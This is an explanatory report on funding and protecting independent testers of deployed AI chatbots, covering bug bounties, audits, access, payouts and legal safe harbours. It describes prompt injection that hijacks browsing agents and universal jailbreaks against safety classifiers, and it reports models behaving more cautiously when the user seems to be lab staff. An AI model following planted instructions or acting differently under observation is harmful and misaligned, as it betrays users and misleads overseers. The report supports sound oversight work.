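# Funding and Protecting Independent Outside Testers of Deployed AI Systems

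## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what they need

An outside tester tests an AI system without working for the company that made it. This section covers deployed systems, which the public or business customers can already use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and the products that other firms build on the same models. Some outside testers are bounty hunters, who look for flaws under a scheme called a bug bounty, in which the company pays them for each report it accepts. Auditors work by agreement with the company and check its claims or practices against a standard, often using information that the public never sees. Monitors work for consumer groups and other civil society bodies, which test products repeatedly in the public interest and take no money from the makers.

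AI companies test their own products, and the usual argument for outside testing is that they have an interest in the results. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a write-up by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The companies concede part of this. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can, "in appropriate contexts", confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement the company's expertise.

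### One faulty chatbot and three testers

*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a test of ChatGPT's responses to teenagers and its warnings to parents. In October 2026 researchers set up four pairs of accounts, one pair each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. Each pair linked a parent's account to a teenager's account, registered to a 13-year-old. The researchers judged 49 of the chatbot's 120 first answers harmful. When the British and Irish teenagers' accounts began asking about self-harm and suicide, their parents' accounts received a warning in 15 minutes or less. The American and Canadian parents' accounts got none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended.

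One pair per country is too few to show whether the country caused the difference. A staged rollout or chance could also explain it. Still, it is a good example of the faults that outside testers look for, in which a chatbot fails some of its users in a way that no single user would notice.

A bounty hunter testing this chatbot would look for something repeatable, such as a phrasing that gets past its refusals every time. The company pays if its staff accept the report, and they are the first and possibly the only people to read it. The missing alert in Canada is less promising as a bounty report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that OpenAI took vulnerabilities through one form and harmful content through another. Google defined four categories of prompt attack, accepted three of them in its reward programme, and sent complaints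 about content elsewhere. A hunter who has only a bad answer to show may well be reporting it to the wrong place.

An auditor would start instead with the company's claim that it warns parents. The auditor would ask how the system decides that a conversation warrants a warning, how many warnings it sent last month in each country, and who looked at the numbers before launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an outside auditor should check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assess the company's practices against the standards that apply to it. Both tasks, they say, require "deep, secure access" to information the public does not have. The company usually pays for the audit. Its board and executives may read the whole report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

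A monitor would do roughly what the October researchers did, but repeatedly and with more accounts. It would pose as an ordinary family in each country, ask what a child might ask, and publish the comparison for parents, journalists and regulators. Its money has to come from members, donors or public grants. Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, did this kind of work on ChatGPT for Teens and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

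The word "flaw" needs a broad definition to cover all three. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define it as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They use "incident" only for a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. By these definitions, the parents' missing alert is a flaw from the day of launch, whether or not a child has come to harm.

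### Why the testing has to continue after release

An outsider's test of a chatbot describes the system as it was at the time of the test. Afterward, the company swaps the underlying model or adjusts the software around it, often without telling anyone, and users' habits change too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when written may mislead "within days or weeks", and they want findings to include conditions under which they expire.

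On any one day, Claude is available in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface (API) or other firms' software, so two testers may be testing different products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the channel and the user's location, since local law can matter. Most of the reporting forms in the survey had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box. An engineer could do little with a report that "ChatGPT does not warn parents", because it omits these details and would be false for users in Ireland.

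Outside testers can also examine uses that nobody at the company thought of. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, doubt that in-house safety teams are large or diverse enough to represent users around the world. They list flaws that outsiders found only after release, including vulnerabilities in languages with little training data. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public AI testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, starts its guidance from the fact that companies deploy AI "across borders, industries, and languages", and calls third-party evaluators crucial. Some failures also depend on which country a user asks about. In July 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders, a failure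 that testers will miss if they never ask about such leaders.

Testing after release finds harm after it has begun. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit research lab Transluce, makes a similar complaint about sampling real conversations, which he says "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That is a good reason to test before release as well, but earlier testing would not help the Canadian parent, whose problem may not have existed until the product reached Canada.

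### What an ordinary account can show

The October test needed eight accounts and some time. Anyone with a subscription can check whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, shows warnings, or does worse in Kiswahili than in English. This is account-level access. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly accessible products.

The company that runs a chatbot controls who can examine it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can use a search engine without an account and can read other people's posts on social media, whereas a prominent chatbot requires an account and shows its answers to one person at a time.

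A tester with only an account also learns very little about causes. Longpre and colleagues note that when a chatbot declines a question, an outsider cannot tell whether a separate filter caught the input, the model itself refused, or the user interface cut the answer off. The missing alerts are similarly hard to explain. The system may have failed to recognise the conversation as dangerous, the company may not have switched the feature on in Canada, or an email may have gone astray. Each cause needs a different fix, and only someone with inside access can tell which it was.

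Non-public access comes in many levels and can include the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), internal test results, incident reports and staff interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

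In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its first on-site assessors. The arrangements differ a good deal. Apollo Research, which studies whether models try to subvert human control, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce gets six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's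 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some researchers thought the programme fell far short of the company's promise. Outside evaluators typically lack sufficient model access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. But in August 2026 Transluce reported that models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. With employees of AI labs, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer, though Krywko writes that the effects were small on average. An auditor inside the company might therefore see a slightly better-behaved chatbot than a 13-year-old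 does, which is an argument for keeping ordinary accounts even where testers have deeper access.

### The documents that bind a tester

Everyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service, the company's legal rules for its users. These terms require users to follow the usage policy, which lists what they may and may not do with the system. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain that these policies generally forbid users from getting the system to give a range of undesirable answers, well beyond those the law forbids. Breaking the policy breaches the terms, and the company can then close the account or sue.

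This is awkward for testers, because their work involves drawing out undesirable answers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven major developers it examined offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The policies can also change while testing is under way. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a usage policy aimed at people who repeatedly abuse Claude, and *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) describes the accompanying bans. A tester who badgers a chatbot for an afternoon to see whether it gives way could look much like an abusive user in the company's logs.

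A company's vulnerability disclosure policy helps outside testers to some extent. It sets out what they may probe, how they should report what they find, and on what terms they may disclose it. It may come with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who keep to the rules.

A non-disclosure agreement binds the tester to secrecy about what the company shows them. Companies commonly require one in exchange for non-public access, so auditors sign them, while monitors who work from ordinary accounts usually don't have to. The agreement's scope matters more than its existence. Covering only passwords and customers' data does the public no harm, but covering "non-public information" in general can prevent the tester from publishing what they found.

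### What came from software security and from accounting

Before chatbots existed, software companies were already running bounty programs, which let strangers attack their products on agreed terms and paid them for the holes they reported. Security researchers had faced lawsuits and legal threats, and the US Department of Justice did not issue guidance against charging people for good-faith security research until 2022. Such research aims to find and fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm. AI companies adopted much of the existing bounty system. Anthropic's reporting form runs on HackerOne and one of OpenAI's runs on Bugcrowd, both established bounty platforms. In July 2023, many AI companies also promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI judged that by February 2025 some were rewarding reports of security flaws, but few were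 doing much for safety research. Part of the reason may be that a security hole usually either lets the attacker in or does not, whereas a harmful answer depends on who asked and how, and may not recur on a second try.

AI audits are modeled on financial audits. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an outside accountant reads them in confidence and publishes an opinion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI. They argue that companies already give financial auditors, prospective buyers and product testing laboratories access to secrets under controlled terms, and that AI developers could do the same. They also propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence a given audit deserves. The analogy is imperfect because accountants check the books against settled rules, while standards for AI assessment, according to Brundage and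 colleagues, are only beginning to form, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. AI audits also share an old problem with financial audits, which is that the audited company picks and pays the auditor.

### Money, access, protection, and the right to publish

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on behalf of evaluators who work inside AI companies. They asked for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering, access like that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and public release of findings after a time-limited round of redactions. This is a fair list of what any outside tester needs, including those who don't work inside the companies,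 although they also need credit for the flaws they find.

Bounty hunters' most immediate need is money, since they earn nothing for weeks of work that turn up nothing. Monitors and nonprofit evaluators rely on foundations, whose support Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls "unpredictable and insufficient". Evaluators who refuse a company's fee can still depend on the company. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who come. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that a job offer or the hope of another invitation can sway an evaluator as effectively as a fee. He cites an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, though he does not show that the talks changed the result. He objects that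 the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether staff work for the company at the time but no specific question about pending offers.

Access is less useful when someone else can withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed twelve African evaluation projects and who controlled their computing power, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed their project but did not control its resources never reached more than partial independence. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the paper counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, which overstates the evaluator's control if the grant runs out in a year. The direction of the finding is still convincing, because a monitor who needs the company's free credits for next year's test risks losing them by publishing this year's results.

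Retaliation can be as mild as closing a researcher's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or appeal. A suspension affects more than one study, because researchers often use the same account for their other work, and colleagues who hear about the suspension choose safer questions.

The companies have pushed hardest over the right to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But by mid-October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) had cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. The sources are anonymous, but the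 terms Transluce published a month later partly fit their account. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Outside testers can get credit more easily than the other things they need, and they may get it instead of those things. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The report lists them as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

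## How bug bounties pay for findings

In a bug bounty, outsiders look for flaws at their own expense, and the company's staff decide afterwards which reports to pay for. AI companies adopted this procedure from software firms, and it suits some AI flaws well and others hardly at all.

### One report, from scope to payment

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger plants instructions in a web page for an AI agent to follow. A tester could report, for example, that ChatGPT's browsing agent, which visits websites and acts for the user, sometimes follows such instructions and gives away the user's private details.

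The company sets a bounty's scope before anyone tests. OpenAI pays for a prompt injection if the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker.

The quality of a tester's report can matter more than the seriousness of the flaw. Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft has sorted reports into Complete and Not Complete. A complete report has clear steps to reproduce the flaw, a minimal working demonstration, the affected version and the conditions an attacker needs. It also explains the root cause "to the extent possible", though a tester with an ordinary account may not be able to explain much. In the Copilot programme, a missing element reduces the reward by nine-tenths. A critical code-injection flaw pays $30,000 with a complete report and $3,000 without one, while a moderate flaw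 of the same type pays $5,000 with a complete report. Microsoft previously paid more for weak reports. At a live hacking event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, it offered $10,000 for even the lowest-quality report of a critical code-injection flaw.

The attack also has to be repeatable. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to succeed at least 50% of the time, but its announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, which affects how likely an attack is to qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a one in four chance of succeeding in at least 10 of 20 attempts, but almost no chance of succeeding in at least 100 of 200.

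*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late spring 2026, calls the 50% threshold far too high. The objection is convincing when an attacker can keep trying for free. If planted text works on one agent in ten and ten thousand agents visit the page, the attacker hijacks about a thousand of them. The threshold does make it easier for the company's engineers to check whether a repair worked. If the attack used to succeed half the time, five failures in a row give them 95% confidence that something has changed. If it used to succeed one time in 20, they need 59. But a machine can easily run 59 attempts, so this is a weak reason to turn away a serious flaw. OpenAI may be less strict in practice, since the post quotes programme rules that allow less reliable exploits with a high impact if the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke.

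The report now goes to triage, which sorts incoming reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope, and assigns each valid one a severity. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams do this themselves and may move a report from one programme to the other. AI companies publish little about the work involved, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, have published more. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour. They dismissed most reports quickly, but assessment could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people. If a flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the person who reported it.

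AI companies decide whether a submission qualifies for a bounty. Microsoft applies its own severity scale and may reject any submission at its sole discretion. Under the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic reserves the right to determine whether a vulnerability exists.

A tester can find a real flaw and still earn nothing. When two people report the same flaw to Anthropic, it pays only the first whose report its staff can fully reproduce. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. In May 2026, Anthropic was reworking the prompts that Claude Code, its programming agent, uses to ask permission to run commands, and it warned that it would probably close new reports in that area as duplicates. Without such a warning, an outsider usually can't see what the company's engineers are already fixing.

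### What the AI companies buy

Public bug bounty programmes generally don't pay for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer something it should refuse. Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, with a top base reward of $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can bring that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The programme pays for reports of problems such as rogue actions by an AI system, leaks of sensitive data and theft of a model, but not for getting Gemini to produce forbidden text.

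OpenAI and Anthropic pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, in separate programmes that admit testers by application. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt or method that makes a model answer a whole range of questions it should refuse. In July 2026 OpenAI turned its temporary biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. To win it, a tester must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI defined in advance. OpenAI decides whether to give smaller awards for partial success.

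Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the newest model, protected by Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous content. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It offered $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, the latter in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

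The table compares the main terms. The $7,500 maximum for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the figure at launch, taken from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

| Programme and date of terms | Scope | Main exclusions | Entry conditions | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Prompt injection that works at least 50% of the time; other harmful acts by agents; leaks of proprietary information; evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Public, through Bugcrowd | $7,500 at launch |
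| OpenAI, Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, on GPT-5.6 and later | GPT-5.5 after July 27, 2026 | Application, ChatGPT account, non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Model Safety, spring 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats | Ordinary security flaws, which have their own programme | Application through HackerOne, non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
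| Google, AI programme, October 2025 | Rogue actions, data leaks, phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content; hallucinations | Reporter must verify the flaw | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot, October 2026 | Security flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot | Content problems; leaks of the system prompt; injections that affect only the attacker | Personal account; complete report for full pay | $30,000, more at Microsoft's discretion |

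OpenAI pays $50,000 for a jailbreak in its biology programme and nothing for one in another programme. The biology programme has a fixed set of questions, so staff can mark a submission much like an exam. They have no answer key for a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT rude or gets it to repeat something anyone can find with a search engine, which are OpenAI's own examples of what it won't pay for.

Conventional security flaws earn the highest rewards. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward in its general bug bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 23 times the safety programme's maximum at launch.

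### What testers earn

Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what testers earn. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the programme's Bugcrowd page showed two rewards, averaging $500. OpenAI's older security programme had by then paid rewards for 417 flaws, and its average reward over the previous three months was $590.95.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that the safety programme had paid six rewards by late spring, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. The minimum reward is also $250, so every reward in those months must have been for that amount. These figures don't give the programme's total spending, because the count covers its whole life and the average covers only three months. The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards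 could represent anything from about two months of reports to nearly a year.

Six is a small number whichever date is right. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possibilities it lists are that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.

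The larger totals cover more than chatbots' behaviour. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers across all its bounty programmes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*). The average was about $35,600 each, but it excludes everyone who submitted reports and earned nothing, and a few very large rewards may account for much of the total.

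A tester deciding whether to take part can do a rough calculation:

expected income = (chance of acceptance × reward) − cost

If finding and documenting a prompt injection takes 20 hours, and the tester could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, the work costs the tester $800. A reasonable guess for the chance of acceptance is 15%, which is about the share of reports that curl's maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities in early 2026, though an AI company's share may be quite different. At a reward of $500, the tester's expected income is $75, for an expected loss of $725. Even a tester who was certain of acceptance would lose $300. At the launch maximum of $7,500, the expected gain is $325, and the break-even reward is about $5,300.

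The jailbreak prizes are larger, but they take more work to win. If an attempt at the $50,000 prize takes 100 hours and costs the tester $4,000, the tester needs at least an 8% chance of winning to break even, ignoring partial awards. Most people's chances may be lower. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers, with up to $15,000 on offer, without finding a universal jailbreak.

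These sums help explain who takes part. Specialists do because they find flaws faster and have more of their reports accepted, and other people do because they enjoy the work or want the reputation. In principle, a tester in a poorer country has an advantage. At $5 an hour, the 20 hours cost $100, so a $1,000 reward at the same 15% chance gives an expected gain of $50, provided the company can get the money to them. A consumer group can't plan a year's work around bounties because it has to pay its salaried staff even in months when no reports are accepted.

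### Harms that are not single faults

The October 2026 test of ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts produced two findings: harmful answers and a failure to warn Canadian and American parents. The missing warnings might qualify for a bounty, because OpenAI considers, case by case, flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and switching on an alert is a discrete step. The harmful answers would be less likely to qualify. A reporter could show each of them, but the remedy might be to retrain the model, and no outsider can write that up as a recommended fix.

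A statistical harm may not be visible in any single answer. If a chatbot discourages 20% of men who ask about starting a business and 25% of otherwise identical women, each answer could still look sensible. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,100 conversations for each group. The bounty forms ask for a working demonstration, which in this case would be the dataset of those conversations.

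Anthropic's rule for security flaws, which pays nothing for duplicate reports, would make matters worse by leaving replications unpaid. A second team that independently finds the same gap between men and women has done something valuable, since the first result may have been chance or an artefact of the wording. The rule makes sense for software holes, because a second report of the same hole is worth little to the company. Bounties are also a poor fit for slow harms. A tester who suspects that a companion chatbot makes lonely people lonelier over six months must follow users for that long without pay, and the company may replace the model in the meantime.

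When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it was already sending model safety issues to a separate form, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. Its newer safety programme excludes disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", a phrase quoted in the forum post. The exclusion has some merit, because a company that promised money for every biased or unpleasant answer could not predict how much it would spend. Anthropic and Microsoft invite reports of these problems, Anthropic through an email address and Microsoft through an "AI derived harm" category in its reporting portal, but they do not pay for most of these reports.

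Bias bounties were an attempt to pay people for finding this kind of harm. Twitter ran the best-known one in the summer of 2021, when Rumman Chowdhury led its machine learning ethics team. The company published the code for the algorithm it had used to crop photos for previews, and gave entrants about a week to show whom the cropping harmed. Judges scored entries partly on how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The first prize was $3,500, and the five prizes totaled $7,000.

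Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the contest by making small changes to artificial faces and showing that the algorithm favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other winners found that it tended to crop out elderly and disabled people, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. None of these findings would have qualified as a security flaw. A contest avoids open-ended costs because the organisers fix the total payout in advance, and it also lets judges compare unlike harms.

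However, Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping, so the findings posed little threat. The team that ran the contest lost most of its members in the layoffs of November 2022. The US Department of Defense held a bias bounty for chatbots in early 2024, again with prizes and a closing date. Such contests test a system at one point in time, and nobody is paid to check it again after the next update.

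### When reports became cheap

The income formula also explains what went wrong with open bounties in 2026. In an invented example, an AI agent searches for flaws and writes reports at a cost of $2 each, and only one report in a hundred is valid and earns $500. The sender makes an average of $3 per report, so sending thousands is profitable. If someone at the company spends an hour on each report, at $50 an hour, the company pays $5,000 in wages to find one $500 flaw. Real open bounties faced the same kind of imbalance because they had relied on reports taking effort to write.

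Stenberg had complained about junk reports to curl through much of 2025, and the project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. According to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk then disappeared, and the share of reports that identified a real vulnerability recovered to 15 or 16%, slightly above its level before AI-written reports. But almost every report now used AI, and reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, so the maintainers had more work than before. Removing the reward probably drove off the people who were only after money, but it did not stop the growth in the number of people who could find real problems. Better AI models may also explain some of the improvement in quality.

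In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May the curl team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since October 26 they have asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where anyone can help assess them, and they keep only the serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. He described the change as part of "a survival strategy".

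On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which had offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. The company blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

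The closure was narrower than some headlines suggested. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, noted that Google still takes reports about the open-source programme's supply chain and that flaws closely linked to its AI products go to the separate AI programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it points researchers to its other bounties and to a scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, which puts more of the work on the person seeking payment.

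GitHub, the code-hosting company, kept its bounty open but made it much less attractive to researchers it had not invited. In *Raising the bar*, it first asked researchers for working demonstrations and told them that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. It then split the programme in two from July 27, 2026 (*Next chapter*, 2026). Invited researchers earn $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and $1,000 for a low-severity one, while everyone else earns $5,000 and $250. An invitation requires one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without a track record on HackerOne get up to four submissions to start building one.

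This is a sensible way to shorten a queue, and four attempts are probably enough for a skilled security researcher with a real discovery. But it would work badly for the people AI companies hear from least. For example, a teachers' association that has found a chatbot giving poor answers in Kiswahili has no record of critical findings, and it can't build one under most current terms because its findings don't count as vulnerabilities.

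Companies are also doing more of the searching for flaws themselves, or choosing who does it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from the firm Cathedral would work with its staff to attack its systems using OpenAI's own models. Anthropic scans important open-source projects that sign up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first email to curl arrived on November 5 and listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. At the autumn 2025 rate, curl would have received that many reports in about three months. Most came with a way to reproduce the flaw, and many with a suggested repair, but the maintainers still had to check all 45. Stenberg did not complain, since curl had asked for the scan, and he thought somebody else with a capable model would have sent the flaws if Anthropic had not.

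## How testers are protected from lawsuits and account bans

A bug bounty gives a tester permission as well as a chance of payment. OpenAI's public safety programme invites outsiders to attack its agents, so a tester who keeps to the published scope has little reason to fear being sued by OpenAI. The researchers who set up family accounts on ChatGPT in October 2026 to test its answers to teenagers had no such invitation, and people who test chatbots for bias usually don't have one either. Both groups rely on a patchwork of company promises and government policies, most of which predate chatbots or cover only security flaws.

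### What a tester risks in the United States

Testers often break a company's terms of service in the course of their work, and this is their most likely source of trouble. The company could sue, but closing the tester's account is easier because it requires no lawyer or judge. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, compared seven developers in early 2024. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process.

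The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. For years, people worried that breaking a website's terms could count as going beyond authorised access. The Supreme Court removed much of that worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains that, under the ruling, the ban on unauthorised access does not cover people who are allowed to see data but look at it for an improper purpose. A tester who logs in to their own account and asks a chatbot hostile questions seems to be in a similar position. A tester who opens another account after being banned is in a weaker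 position, because the company can argue that they had no authorisation at all.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technological lock on a copyrighted work, such as the lock on a DVD or e-book. A chatbot is copyrighted software too, and a company's lawyer could describe its filters and usage limits as locks. The owner can sue, and a wilful violation for private financial gain can be a crime.

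Of these risks, only account bans have actually happened to AI testers. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and they said Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or what each researcher had done.

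The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper and showed that Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to infringe copyright may face legal action or a permanent ban.

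Account suspensions also affected a study of jailbreaks called Masterkey, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) describes. The researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment and ran only a small test on it, because it was optimised for Chinese and its maker, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. They reported no such trouble with OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

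AI testers have so far feared lawsuits more than they have faced them. In 2024, supporters of a copyright exemption for AI research could not show the Copyright Office a concrete example of a company threatening a tester under section 1201. The closest case was a February 2024 court filing in which OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright suit. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so the accusation is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a researcher. The fear still has a basis, because security researchers have faced claims under the anti-hacking law and people who monitor social media have received cease-and-desist letters.

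Longpre and colleagues say that fear leads some researchers to test text instead of images, which would be more provocative, and some to share findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with the work. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out anyone the risks deterred entirely, so it could understate the problem.

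### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 coauthors published a paper asking AI companies to make two voluntary promises. They published it with an open letter, which some of them introduced in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The first promise is a legal safe harbour, in which the company agrees not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. The company treats the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any term of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

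Under the second promise, a technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, and it may not restrict research because the results could hurt its interests. It must also offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it wrongly penalised. Both promises would cover any flaw in the system's behaviour, including answers that the usage policy prohibits. Existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to someone's account.

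In return, researchers accept duties that are already common in security work:

- They test only the systems that the company has put in scope, without disrupting them or making them worse for other users.
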